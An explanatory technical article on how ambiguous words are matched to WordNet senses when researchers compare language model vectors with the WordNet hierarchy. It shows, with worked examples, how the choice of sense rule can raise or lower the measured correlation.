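# Matching ambiguous words to WordNet senses when comparing language model activations with a taxonomy

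## Why does a word not correspond to one point in WordNet?

WordNet is a database of English words that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began to build in 1985. It groups words by meaning and links each meaning to a more general one. For example, a dog is a kind of canine, a canine is a kind of animal, and so on up to a single most general concept. Researchers compare this hierarchy with how language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, represent words. A language model represents words as vectors, which are long lists of numbers that can be treated as points in a space with many dimensions. If a model organises concepts hierarchically, words with closely related meanings in WordNet should lie closer together in that space than words from distant branches.

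WordNet has a separate point for each meaning of a word, and "bank" has ten meanings as a noun alone. The model's vectors, however, represent strings of letters, such as "bank". Before comparing distances, a researcher has to choose which of the ten points to match with the word, and the distances depend on that choice.

### Tokens, activations and unembedding vectors

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary that typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A common word such as "bank" is usually one token, while a rarer one such as "escarpment" may be split into several. "Bank", "bank" and "banks" can also be three separate tokens, although a dictionary would put them under one heading.

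At each layer, the model computes a vector for every token in a text, called the token's activation at that layer. Before the first layer, the vector for "bank" carries no information about the surrounding words. The layers add this information, so the activation for "bank" in a sentence about a canoe comes to differ from its activation in a sentence about a mortgage. Some models, such as BERT, use the words both before and after the token, while the kind used in chatbots usually use only the words before it.

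Activations can therefore reflect a word's meaning in a particular text, but they are not labeled with that meaning. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Word Senses and WordNet*, contrast a dictionary's discrete list of senses with the continuous space of such vectors, which has no built-in boundaries between senses.

Models also have another set of vectors at the output end. To predict the next token, a typical model takes its final activation, h, and computes a score for every token w in the vocabulary:

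score(w) = u_w · h

Here u_w is the unembedding vector of token w, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing the results. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. Training sets u_w, which then stays fixed, so the token "bank" has the same unembedding vector whether the text is about rivers or loans.

The problem is worse with unembedding vectors than with activations taken from full sentences. A researcher using unembedding vectors has only one point for "bank" and no context to show which meaning it represents. Activations give a new point each time the word occurs, and a reader can usually tell from the sentence which meaning applies. That advantage disappears if the researcher feeds the model the word on its own, or averages its activations over many sentences without separating the meanings.

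### Words, senses and synsets

In *Introduction to WordNet*, Miller, Beckwith and colleagues (1993) described the attempt to organise vocabulary by meaning rather than spelling as the database's most ambitious feature. They described a table with a column for every word form and a row for every meaning. A cell has an entry if that form can express that meaning. A word form is ambiguous if its column has more than one entry, and two forms are synonyms if they have entries in the same row.

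In WordNet, a lemma is the dictionary form of a word, so "banks" falls under "bank". Each lemma has one or more senses, the meanings WordNet lists for it. A synset, short for "synonym set", is the set of lemmas that share one sense, and it corresponds to a row of the imagined table. Synsets are the nodes of the WordNet hierarchy, and each has a gloss, a short definition written for human readers.

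A word can belong to several synsets, and a synset can contain several words. The noun "bank" belongs to ten synsets, and the one for the financial institution also contains "depository financial institution", "banking concern" and "banking company". *WordNet Structure* (Bond, 2026) gives 156,584 words, 206,978 senses and 117,659 synsets for an English edition based on WordNet 3.0, an average of about 1.3 senses per word and 1.8 lemmas per synset. According to Jurafsky and Martin, nouns average 1.23 senses and verbs 2.16, so "bank" has unusually many senses for a noun.

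The table below lists the noun senses of *bank*. Their order and direct hypernyms (the next more general synsets) come from the entry for *bank* in HyperDic, an online dictionary that reproduces WordNet. The senses and their order are those of WordNet 3.0, released in 2006, which is the version meant in the rest of this section. WordNet orders senses largely by how often each one occurred in hand-tagged text.

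| Order | Noun sense of "bank" | Direct hypernym |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sloping land, especially beside water | slope |
| 2 | Institution that takes deposits and lends money | financial institution |
| 3 | Long ridge or pile, as of earth | ridge |
| 4 | Row or tier of similar objects, such as switches | array |
| 5 | Stock held in reserve, as in "blood bank" | reserve |
| 6 | Money held by a gambling house | funds |
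| 7 | Sideways slope of a road at a bend | slope |
| 8 | Container for keeping money at home | container |
| 9 | Building where a bank does business | depository |
| 10 | Manoeuvre in which an aircraft tips sideways | flight maneuver |

The word "bank" also has eight verb senses, including tipping an aircraft and depositing money. WordNet keeps verbs and nouns in separate hierarchies, but the model has a single unembedding vector for "bank" that has to cover both.

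### From "bank" to the root

A hypernym is a more general synset that lies directly or indirectly above another. The relation holds between synsets, so "bank" as a word has no hypernym until someone picks a sense. If one picks the riverside sense and follows the links upward, the path is:

bank → slope → geological formation → object → physical entity → entity

The path from the financial sense is longer:

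bank → financial institution → institution → organization → social group → group → abstraction → entity

The riverside sense of *bank* is five links below entity, the root of the noun hierarchy, and the financial sense is seven links below it. Princeton University's *noun.Tops* (2011), the source file for the most general nouns, contains the upper ends of both paths. The paths share only the root, because WordNet separates physical entities from abstractions immediately below it and treats a group, and therefore a company, as an abstraction.

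Tree distance is the number of hypernym links on the shortest path between two synsets. The path from the riverside sense of "bank" to the financial sense goes up five links and down seven, so their tree distance is 12. The riverside sense is much closer to the sloping-road sense, only two links away, because both are directly under slope.

Strictly, WordNet's hierarchy is a directed acyclic graph rather than a tree. Its links have a direction, and following them upward never leads back to the starting point. In a tree, every node except the root has exactly one parent, but a WordNet synset can have several hypernyms. Koeva and Hristov, in *Resolving Multiple Hyperonymy*, counted 1,421 noun synsets with more than one hypernym among the 82,114 in WordNet 3.0. Most of them have two hypernyms, and one has five.

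Fewer than 2% of noun synsets have more than one direct hypernym, but some of these are near the top of the hierarchy and have many synsets below them. For example, person is a kind of organism and also a kind of causal agent. It is three links below the root through causal agent, but six through organism, living thing, whole, object and physical entity. Every kind of person, from singer to banker, inherits both paths, so the definition of tree distance has to specify the shortest path.

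A path connects any two nouns in WordNet because all nouns lead up to entity. Verbs in WordNet 3.0 have no single root, so a study that includes them must either add an artificial one or leave out unconnected pairs. Bond notes that the 2025 edition of Open English WordNet, a successor project, does have a root for verbs.

### Related and unrelated meanings

Linguists distinguish two sorts of ambiguity. Polysemy is ambiguity between related senses, such as a newspaper that someone spills coffee on and a newspaper that fires its editor. Homonymy is ambiguity between senses that merely happen to share a form. Hall Maudslay and Teufel (2022), in *Homonymy Information for English WordNet*, use "bank" as an example of homonymy: the financial sense comes from the Romance languages and the riverside sense from Old Norse. (Usage varies. Jurafsky and Martin call every kind of ambiguity polysemy, and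 reserve "structured polysemy" for cases where the senses are related.)

WordNet does not mark which senses of a word share a historical origin. Its entry for "bank" lists the financial institution, the building it occupies and the side of a river as separate senses in a single list. Hall Maudslay and Teufel tried to supply the missing information by matching WordNet's glosses to definitions in the Oxford English Dictionary, which groups senses by origin. On words they had annotated by hand, their best model reached an F1 score of 0.97, a combined measure of precision and coverage.

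Tree distance does not reliably distinguish related senses of a word from unrelated ones. The institution and building senses of "bank" are related, and English has the same pairing in "school", "university" and "hospital". But the building is a physical object, and its path to the root has seven links, running through depository, facility, artifact, whole, object and physical entity. This path meets the institution's path only at the root, so the two senses are 14 links apart, two more than the unrelated riverside and financial senses.

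Confusing two related senses can move a word a long way in the hierarchy. If a researcher assigns "bank" to the building when the text means the company, the word ends up on the opposite side of the hierarchy, although many readers would hardly notice the difference in meaning. Whether WordNet's distinctions suit this purpose is a separate question.

### The standard comparison

Studies differ in their details, but a basic comparison between a model and WordNet has the following steps:

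1. Choose a set of words, usually nouns that appear in both the model's vocabulary and WordNet.
2. Take one vector for each word. This can be its unembedding vector, an activation from a particular layer, or an average of several activations. If the word consists of more than one token, the researcher also has to combine the vectors of its tokens or leave the word out.
3. **Assign each word to a synset.** This is where the sense rule enters. A sense rule is the procedure by which a study assigns a word, or one occurrence of it, to one or more synsets.
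4. For every pair of words, compute the distance between their vectors and the tree distance between their synsets.
5. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of distances.

The taxonomic correlation compares distances across all pairs of words. A list of n words has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 words give 499,500 pairs of distances to compare. Each word is in 999 of them, and the synset assigned to it affects every one.

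The usual measure in the last step is Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces each distance by its rank, from the closest pair to the most distant, and then computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks:

ρ = cov(R_model, R_tree) / (σ_model × σ_tree)

In this formula, R_model and R_tree are the ranks, cov is their covariance, and the two σ terms are their standard deviations. A value of 1 means that the model and WordNet put the pairs in the same order, 0 means that the ranks have no overall tendency to rise or fall together, and −1 means that the orders are opposite. Ranks suit this comparison because it tests only whether pairs that are further apart in WordNet tend to be further apart in the model, without assuming that one WordNet link corresponds to a fixed length in the model's space. Tree distances are whole numbers and many pairs share the same value, so tied pairs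 receive the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy.

In WordNet, "slope" (the landform) and "institution" (the organisation) are nine links apart. The distance from "bank" to each depends on which sense the sense rule assigns to it. If the rule assigns the riverside sense, "bank" is one link from "slope" and 10 from "institution". If it assigns the financial sense, "bank" is 11 links from "slope" and two from "institution". The closest of the three pairs becomes the most distant, and the most distant becomes the closest, even though the model's vectors and the distances between them stay the same.

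### Fitting the distances with a structural probe

The comparison above uses raw distances between activations. Activations also carry information about grammar, a word's position in the sentence, style and topic, all of which affects these distances. The hierarchy might therefore be present in the activations but hard to detect from raw distances.

A structural probe is a way of looking for it. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the method in 2019 to find grammatical trees in activations. It uses a matrix B that can stretch, shrink or discard directions in the model's space, and it measures distance after B has acted on the vectors:

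d(i,j)² = ||B(h_i − h_j)||²

Here h_i and h_j are the activations for words i and j, and the double bars denote the length of a vector. Researchers fit B by starting from some initial matrix and adjusting its entries step by step to reduce the average gap between the squared distance d(i,j)² and the tree distance for pairs of words in the training data. The language model does not change during this process.

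The formula squares the distance because squared distances can reproduce any tree exactly, given enough dimensions, while ordinary straight-line distances generally cannot. Suppose that every link in a tree has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and that crossing a link means moving one unit in that direction. By Pythagoras's theorem, two nodes with k links between them are √k units apart, so the squared distance is exactly k.

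Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, applied the method to WordNet as well as to grammar. They trained probes on BERT activations for sentences of English web text to predict the tree distance between pairs of nouns and between pairs of verbs in a sentence. On sentences kept out of training, an ordinary structural probe reached a Spearman correlation of about 0.82 at the best layer. The same kind of probe trained on randomly generated trees reached only about 0.24, even on the training data.

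To avoid ambiguity, Limisiewicz and Mareček looked up each word's synset by its lemma and correct part of speech. This separates the noun "bank" from the verb, but the lookup still returns ten noun synsets. The sense rule also matters more here than in the basic comparison, because it determines both the distances researchers fit B to and the distances they test the probe against. If the rule assigns "bank" its river sense in every sentence, including those about mortgages, training adjusts B to match the distances for that sense.

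## How can a wrong sense raise or lower the measured correlation?

A wrong sense gives a word the wrong tree distances. If these distances are unrelated to the model's activations, the taxonomic correlation falls by an amount that is easy to calculate. Real errors often follow a pattern, which can make the correlation fall by less or even rise.

### Random errors

Suppose a study has the right tree distance for a share q of its word pairs. For the rest, the sense rule picked a wrong synset, and the resulting distance is unrelated to both the right distance and the model's distance. Suppose also that the wrong distances have the same distribution as the right ones.

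The standard deviations in the correlation formula stay the same, because the distribution of tree distances does. The right pairs contribute to the covariance as before, while the wrong pairs contribute nothing on average. The result is:

r_measured = q × r_true

This also holds for Spearman's rank correlation, because each tree distance keeps the same rank when the overall distribution does not change.

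A pair normally has the right distance only if both of its words have the right synset. If a share p of the words have the right synset, and errors are independent across words, then the share q of pairs with the right distance is p². With 80% of words right, q is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a true correlation of 0.50 falls by 36%, to 0.64 × 0.50 = 0.32.

| Words with the right synset | Pairs with the right distance | Measured correlation if the true one is 0.50 |
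|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 0.45 |
| 90% | 81% | 0.41 |
| 80% | 64% | 0.32 |
| 70% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.13 |

Wrong senses can mislead a researcher who compares two lists of words. If a sense rule is right for 95% of animal names but only 70% of household objects, a model that organises both equally well could show a correlation of 0.45 for the animals and 0.25 for the objects. Comparing two models on the same list is safer, since random errors shrink both correlations by the same factor.

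Statisticians know this effect from record linkage, which matches records about the same person across databases. A wrong match might pair one person's income with another person's age. *Relaxing the Assumption of Strongly Non-Informative Linkage Error in Secondary Regression Analysis* (Bukke and Slawski, 2025) notes that such mismatches often pull estimated relationships towards zero. *Improved assessment of the accuracy of record linkage* (2020) traces this observation to 1965.

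In principle, a researcher could undo the loss by dividing the measured correlation by q. But q is usually unknown, and a matching program's confidence can be a poor guide to it. *FlexRL* (Robach, van de Wiel and Hof, 2026) linked two waves of an Italian household survey for which the correct matches could be reconstructed. The matching model's scores implied that 2% of the links were wrong, but 16% were. A program that assigns senses to words could be overconfident in the same way, so people need to check a sample of its assignments to estimate q reliably.

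### Where the assumptions fail

A wrong synset affects every pair that contains the word, so errors in pairs are not independent. In a list of 1,000 words, 200 wrong synsets affect 179,900 of the 499,500 pairs. The formula may still describe the average over many such lists, but the result for a single list can differ from that average by much more than it would if the 179,900 errors were independent.

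A few words may also account for most of the possible errors. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) counted WordNet synsets for the words in classic psychology experiments on categories. Most had only one or two, but "running" had 52, and "saw" and "block" had 28 each. They concluded that ambiguity could not account for their findings about how models and people categorise. Such counts show how many words could be matched to a wrong synset, but the effect on a correlation also depends on how far each wrong synset is from the right one.

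A distance computed from a wrong synset can also remain partly right. In 160,000 of the 179,900 affected pairs, only one of the two words has the wrong synset. If the synsets in such a pair meet only at the root, their tree distance is the sum of their depths, so a correctly matched word deep in the hierarchy is still far from its partner. If the model's distances also increase with depth, they still correlate somewhat with the tree distances for these pairs, and the measured correlation is higher than the formula predicts.

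Some wrong synsets are close to the right one. The riverside and sloping-road senses of "bank" are two links apart, so confusing them changes any tree distance by at most two. Bukke and Slawski simulated a similar situation in record linkage. They mismatched about 30% of their records, mostly at low values of the predictor. They shuffled outcomes only among the mismatched records, so many people received the outcome of someone fairly similar to them. The estimated slope shrank by about 12%, whereas mismatching 30% at random would have shrunk it by about 30%.

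The effect of a wrong sense also depends on which taxonomic distances the model distinguishes. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) matched each word to one WordNet node and measured how often pairs of words occur near each other, after allowing for how common each word is. For a small taxonomy of organisms, the curve they fitted to this measure falls by about 71% with each additional link between the two nodes. If a model's distances follow a similar curve, the model hardly distinguishes a pair 10 links apart from a pair 12 links apart, so confusing the two has little effect on the correlation. Changing a distance from one link to 11 lowers the correlation more, because it treats a closely related pair as unrelated.

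### Words whose vector blends several senses

The calculations so far assume that every word has a correct synset. That may not be true of a word form whose single fixed vector represents several senses.

The best-known account of such vectors predates today's chatbots. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied word2vec and GloVe, older methods that learn one static vector for each word form from the words that occur near it. They imagined labeling every occurrence of "tie" with its sense and training a separate vector for each one. According to their theory, the ordinary vector for "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of these sense vectors:

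v_tie ≈ α₁ v_tie1 + α₂ v_tie2 + α₃ v_tie3 + ...

The argument relies on a simplified model of text, in which a slowly changing topic determines which words are likely to appear. In that model, a word's vector is a linear transformation of the average of its contexts. The average for "tie" combines the averages for clothing, drawn matches and its other senses, each weighted by the share of occurrences in which "tie" has that sense. The linear transformation preserves these weights, so the vector for "tie" is a weighted average of the vectors for its senses.

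Arora and colleagues tested this by merging pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous words and training new vectors for them. When they merged only 10 pairs, the predicted and trained GloVe vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. When they merged 30,000 pairs, about 90% of the vocabulary, the average was still 0.77.

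They also tested real ambiguous words, using the glosses and example sentences in WordNet to estimate a vector for each sense. The cosine between a word's vector and the closest weighted sum of its sense vectors averaged 0.72 to 0.76. For comparison, a random vector in their 300-dimensional space would have a cosine of about 0.1 with the best combination of three other random vectors. The weighted sum therefore approximates the word's vector well but leaves part of it unexplained.

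Later work on static vectors mostly fits this account. *Making Sense of Word Embeddings* (2017) reports that the nearest neighbours of "table" included both furniture words and data words, while each sense vector for the word had neighbours of only one kind. In *Probing for Semantic Classes*, Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019) used Wikipedia links to label words with classes such as food and organisation, then trained classifiers to recover a word's classes from its vector. Frequent senses were generally easy to recover, but rare ones were not, as expected if rare senses have small weights.

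Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues also built artificial word vectors by summing separately trained sense vectors. With 300 dimensions and their best type of classifier, equally weighted sums gave an F1 score of 0.83, frequency-weighted sums gave 0.75, and ordinary word vectors gave 0.79. These scores show how much information about the senses each kind of vector retains, but they do not directly test whether an ordinary vector is a weighted sum.

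The evidence for modern language models is less direct. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) assumes that a token's unembedding vector is a weighted sum of concept vectors plus a constant offset, but this does not establish that the weights follow the frequencies of a word's senses. Activations from full sentences need not be blends at all. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, found that activations for different meanings of a word were most distinct in a model's middle layers and became more similar in the late ones. However, averaging a word's activations over many sentences gives exactly a weighted sum of the averages for each sense, with weights equal to each sense's share of the sentences.

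### Why no single synset fits a blended vector

Suppose that "bank" has two senses with vectors a and b, and that its own vector is v = αa + (1 − α)b. The squared distance from v to the vector c of another word is:

||v − c||² = α||a − c||² + (1 − α)||b − c||² − α(1 − α)||a − b||²

The first two terms are the weighted average of the squared distances from the two senses to c. The last term reduces this average because a point between a and b is closer to other points than a and b are on average.

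Let a be the riverside sense, b the financial sense and c the vector for "slope". Give the two senses equal weight, so that α = 0.5, and let the squared distances be 4 from a to c, 10 from b to c, and 10 from a to b. Then:

||v − c||² = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 4.5

The vector for "bank" is almost as close to "slope" as the riverside sense is, even though half of that vector comes from the financial sense. If "institution" has a squared distance of 4 from the financial sense and 10 from the riverside sense, the same calculation gives a squared distance of 4.5 between "bank" and "institution" as well. The squared distance between "slope" and "institution" can still be 10.

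No WordNet synset is close to both "slope" and "institution". The two are nine links apart, so the distances from any third synset to them add up to at least nine. A synset one link from "slope" is therefore at least eight links from "institution". Entity, the root of the hierarchy, is about halfway along the path between them, four links from "slope" and five from "institution". A sense rule cannot reasonably assign "bank" to entity, and any actual sense of "bank" fits badly with either "slope" or "institution".

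If a study represented "bank" by an equal blend of its riverside and financial senses, it would find a poor fit even if the model reproduced WordNet perfectly for individual senses, with every squared distance equal to the tree distance. The riverside sense would be 1 unit from "slope" and 10 from "institution", the financial sense would be 11 from "slope" and 2 from "institution", and the two senses would be 12 units apart. The blend would be 3 units from both "slope" and "institution", which would still be 9 units from each other.

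Blending matters less when one sense dominates. If the financial sense has a weight of 0.9 in the same example, "bank" is about 8.9 units from "slope" and 1.7 from "institution", close to the distances of 11 and 2 for the financial sense alone. A rule that picks the financial sense would then cause little error, but one that picks the riverside sense would reverse the order of the two pairs.

### How errors can raise the correlation

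Random errors weaken a correlation because wrong tree distances are unrelated to the model's distances. More generally, if the right and wrong pairs have the same averages and standard deviations, the measured correlation is a mixture:

r_measured = q × r_right + (1 − q) × r_wrong

Here r_right and r_wrong are the correlations between model distance and assigned tree distance among the right and wrong pairs. Robach and colleagues derive the corresponding formula for the slope of a regression line after record linkage. They note that analysts often assume errors are random, which makes the second term zero, but that the variables used for matching are often related to the ones under study.

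With q = 0.64 and r_right = 0.50, the mixture gives:

| Correlation among the wrong pairs | Measured correlation |
|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.59 |

If a list mixes word pairs that have the right senses with pairs that have wrong ones, and the right pairs are typical of the whole list, the errors raise the measured correlation above the true one only when taxonomy distances from the wrong senses fit the model's distances better than those from the right senses do. This can happen when the errors depend on another property of words that also affects the model's distances.

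The correlation can also rise if pairs with wrong distances differ on average from pairs with right ones. Suppose half of the pairs have wrong distances, and neither group shows any correlation on its own. If the wrong pairs are on average one within-group standard deviation further apart than the right pairs, both in the model and in the assigned tree distances, the ordinary correlation over all pairs is 0.20.

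Wrong senses could raise or lower the correlation if the errors depend on word frequency. *How much does a word weigh?* (2018) reports that word2vec vectors tend to be longer for more frequent words, except for the few most frequent ones. At a given angle, two long vectors are further apart than two short ones, so frequent words will tend to be further apart in that space. If a sense rule mistakenly assigned frequent words to very specific synsets, deep in the hierarchy, their tree distances would tend to be longer too, and the correlation would rise. If it assigned them to overly general synsets, the correlation would tend to fall.

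Sense frequency can also affect vectors. *On the Curious Case of ℓ2 norm of Sense Embeddings* (2022) reports that the squared length of a static sense vector reflects how often the sense occurs, and that this length helps predict a word's most frequent sense. Rules for choosing a sense often use the same frequencies. Comparing only the directions of vectors removes the effect of length, but frequency might affect directions too. Since these results concern static vectors, a study of a language model would need to measure how frequency affects the distances between that model's activations.

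Activations also reflect word form. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) compared neuron activity in nine models for 407 ambiguous nouns and verbs. The same word used with different meanings consistently produced more similar activity than different words with the same meaning. In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively.

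This can reward a sense rule for ignoring context. Suppose that a study includes "bank" once in a sentence about a river and once in a sentence about a mortgage, and assigns both occurrences to the financial institution. The right tree distance between them is 12, but the study records zero. If the shared word form brings the two activations close together, the wrong distance fits the model better than the right one, and the correlation rises. (Lexical leakage, in which a probe scores well because the same words occur in its training and test data, is a related problem.)

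### Choosing senses by the model's own distances

A sense rule can also use the model's distances to choose a word's synset. For example, it might assign "bank" the financial institution sense because its vector is closer to "institution" than to "slope". If the researcher then uses the same distances to test whether the model agrees with WordNet, the test is circular, because the rule has already picked the sense that agrees.

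A model whose distances are random illustrates the effect. The words "bank", "slope" and "institution" form three pairs. With the riverside sense of "bank", their order in WordNet, closest first, is bank–slope, slope–institution, bank–institution. The financial sense reverses this order. The model is equally likely to put the pairs in any of the six possible orders.

The table gives the Spearman correlation for each order under two sense rules. One always picks the riverside sense. The other picks the riverside sense if "bank" is closer to "slope" in the model, and the financial sense if it is closer to "institution".

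| Order of pairs in the model, closest first | Always riverside | Sense chosen from the model |
|---|---|---|
| bank–slope, bank–institution, slope–institution | 0.5 | 0.5 (riverside) |
| bank–slope, slope–institution, bank–institution | 1 | 1 (riverside) |
| slope–institution, bank–slope, bank–institution | 0.5 | 0.5 (riverside) |
| bank–institution, bank–slope, slope–institution | −0.5 | 0.5 (financial) |
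| bank–institution, slope–institution, bank–slope | −1 | 1 (financial) |
| slope–institution, bank–institution, bank–slope | −0.5 | 0.5 (financial) |
| **Average** | **0** | **0.67** |

With a fixed sense, the average correlation is zero, as expected for random distances. When the researcher uses the model to pick the sense, the average is 0.67, although the model contains no information about the hierarchy. The gain would normally be smaller in a long list, because each choice of sense has to fit hundreds of pairs at once. But words with many senses offer more chances of a good match.

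Using vectors to choose a sense can be reasonable for other purposes. *You Shall Know the Most Frequent Sense by the Company it Keeps* (2018) describes a method for finding the sense of a word that people use most often. The method builds a vector for each sense and looks for the one closest to vectors representing the word, its companions and its translation. Tagged text can show whether the method succeeds. Circularity would arise only if someone used the chosen senses to test the hierarchy in the same vectors. The closest-sense rule, which gives each pair of words the shortest tree distance between any of their senses, avoids this circularity because it uses only WordNet.

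A researcher who chooses senses from the model can estimate how much the choice adds to the correlation by repeatedly shuffling the vectors among the words, choosing the senses again with the same rule and recomputing the correlation. Shuffling breaks the link between each word and its vector, so the average of these correlations is the baseline the rule produces without any real agreement between the model and WordNet. In the example with "bank", that baseline is 0.67. A researcher can also avoid reusing the same distances by choosing each word's sense from its distances to one set of words and computing the correlation from its distances to another.

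## Which sense should a word without context be given?

A researcher has no surrounding sentence to help identify a word's sense when using its unembedding vector or feeding the word to the model on its own. Some rules pick a single sense, while others combine the distances for several senses or count the word under every synset that lists it.

### The first-sense rule

The simplest choice is the first-sense rule, which assigns every word to the sense WordNet lists first. WordNet takes its order mainly from SemCor, a part of the Brown Corpus in which people tagged words with WordNet senses. The more often the taggers chose a sense, the higher WordNet lists it. Senses they never chose come last, in an order unrelated to frequency. If they chose none of a word's senses, its first sense is arbitrary. WordNet 3.0 lists the novelist Stephen Crane as the first sense of "crane", ahead of the machine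 and the bird.

Researchers can easily adopt the first-sense rule without noticing. Many look up words with NLTK, a Python library for processing language. In NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet*, a search for "dog" returns eight synsets, seven for nouns and one for a verb. A program that takes the first synset in such a list applies the rule. If the program does not specify a part of speech, nouns come first, so it matches "run" to the sense of a score in baseball.

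Specifying the part of speech helps only sometimes. The verb "dog" has one synset, to chase, but the noun has seven, including the animal, a frump, a cad, a frankfurter, an andiron and a pawl (a catch that stops a wheel from turning backwards).

In 2017 Alessandro Raganato, José Camacho-Collados and Roberto Navigli combined five standard test sets for word sense disambiguation, the task of choosing a word's sense in a text. WordNet's first sense was right for about 65% of the tagged words overall, about 68% of nouns and 50% of verbs. These figures include words with only one sense, for which the first sense is always right, so accuracy on ambiguous words is lower.

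The 68% is a share of occurrences, so it does not mean that WordNet puts the wrong sense first for 32% of nouns. If a noun has its first sense in 70% of its occurrences, the rule is wrong 30% of the time for activations taken from sentences. But the noun's unembedding vector reflects all its occurrences at once, and for that vector the first sense is the best single choice.

For a bare word, the first-sense rule fails more seriously when WordNet's sense order does not match the model's training text. SemCor has only about 226,000 tagged words, from texts printed in the United States in 1961, while Google trained the small language model Gemma-2B on three trillion tokens. Many lemmas occur in SemCor only a few times, so one unusual text can decide which sense comes first. WordNet 3.0 lists "tiger" first as a fierce or audacious person and second as the animal, so the first-sense rule puts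 "tiger" more than ten links from "lion" instead of two.

"Bank" is probably another such case. WordNet 3.0 lists the riverside sense first because it has 25 tagged occurrences, against 20 for the financial sense. The financial sense is almost certainly much more common in the web pages, books and news that language models train on. If it dominates the unembedding vector, the vector is closer to "institution", but the first-sense rule places "bank" close to "slope".

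### Finding the most common sense in untagged text

In 2004 Diana McCarthy and colleagues proposed a way to find a word's most common, or predominant, sense without hand-tagged text. The method first searches a corpus for the word's neighbours, the words that occur in the most similar contexts. Each neighbour then divides a vote among the word's senses according to how similar it is to each of them in WordNet:

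score(s) = Σₙ sim(w, n) × wn(s, n) / Σₛ′ wn(s′, n)

Here w is the word, s is one of its senses and n is a neighbour. The term sim(w, n) measures how similar the contexts of w and n are, and wn(s, n) measures how close s is in WordNet to the nearest sense of n. The denominator sums over all the senses of w, so a neighbour close to every sense favours none of them.

Suppose that "bank" has two neighbours, "lender" and "shore". "Lender" has a context similarity of 0.3 and gives 80% of its vote to the financial sense and 20% to the riverside sense. "Shore" has a context similarity of 0.1 and gives 10% of its vote to the financial sense and 90% to the riverside sense. The financial sense scores 0.24 + 0.01 = 0.25 and the riverside sense scores 0.06 + 0.09 = 0.15, so the method picks the financial sense.

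On the nouns in one standard test set of general text, the senses McCarthy and colleagues found were right 64% of the time, compared with 69% for first senses from SemCor. However, a researcher can run their method on any corpus, including a sample of a model's training data. Learning sense frequencies from untagged text helps most for lemmas that SemCor lacks.

For comparisons with WordNet, however, the method is partly circular. It picks the sense of a word that is closest in WordNet to the words that occur in similar contexts. Language models also learn from the contexts in which words occur, so their vectors will tend to agree with a sense chosen this way. One alternative is to run a disambiguation program on individual sentences from the training data and count the senses it assigns. But such programs usually learn from SemCor, so they may favor the senses that are common there.

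### An early test with an incompletely stated rule

The WordNet probes of Limisiewicz and Mareček show how much can depend on the rule for choosing senses, even when the model sees full sentences. The probes reached a correlation of about 0.82. A variant that only rotates the space and then rescales each axis reached about 0.80, but rescaling without rotating first reached 0.56, so the information is not neatly aligned with the model's own axes.

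Limisiewicz and Mareček looked up words by lemma and part of speech. This can return several synsets, and they do not state which one they used. If they took the first, as a simple lookup would, they applied the first-sense rule to every sentence.

Their high scores would then be surprising if the probe measured only what words mean in context. If the first sense was right for 68% of the nouns, as in the standard tests, and errors were random, a probe that recovered every noun's meaning in context would still score only about 0.46 (0.68 × 0.68) on noun pairs.

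A probe could score near 0.82 only by also reproducing many of the wrong distances, which it could do by learning where the rule places each word form. Real errors often pick a sense close to the correct one, which would raise the limit above 0.46. Still, a high correlation under a fixed rule is weak evidence that the model places a word according to its meaning in a given sentence.

The correlation for distance peaked at the sixth of the model's 24 layers. Activations there contain less information about the context than those in later layers, which would help a probe that relies on word forms. But early layers may also represent word meaning more clearly, so the location of the peak is not enough to determine what the probe uses.

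### The closest pair of senses

Philip Resnik, who proposed a measure of similarity based on WordNet in 1995, defined the similarity of two words as that of their most similar pair of senses. Applied to tree distance, this becomes the closest-sense rule:

d(x, y) = min tree(s, t), over all senses s of x and t of y

The main argument for this rule comes from human judgements. Psychologists have often asked people to rate how similar two words are without context. Mohammad and Hirst (2006) argue in *Distributional Measures of Semantic Distance* that people probably compare the words' closest senses. Most would call "bank" and "interest" related, although the riverside sense of "bank" is unrelated to the attention sense of "interest".

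The ratings are also consistent, which suggests that people settle on the same senses. Mohammad and Hirst report that average ratings of 30 noun pairs collected in 1991 correlated at 0.97 with ratings of the same pairs from 1965. In a study of verbs, the correlation between raters was 0.76 without context and 0.79 with it, so context made little difference.

These results support the closest-sense rule as an account of how people compare words. A person sees both words before settling on a sense, and can think of "bank" as a riverside when comparing it with "slope" and as a company when comparing it with "institution". A model's unembedding vector for "bank", however, is fixed, so it is the same in both comparisons.

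The table below shows the consequences. It uses only the riverside and financial senses of "bank" and one sense each for "slope" and "institution".

| Sense rule | bank–slope | bank–institution | slope–institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sense (riverside) | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Financial sense | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| Closest sense | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Plain mean | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Mean weighted by SemCor counts (25 to 20) | 5.4 | 6.4 | 9 |
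| Mean with 90% weight on the financial sense | 10 | 2.8 | 9 |

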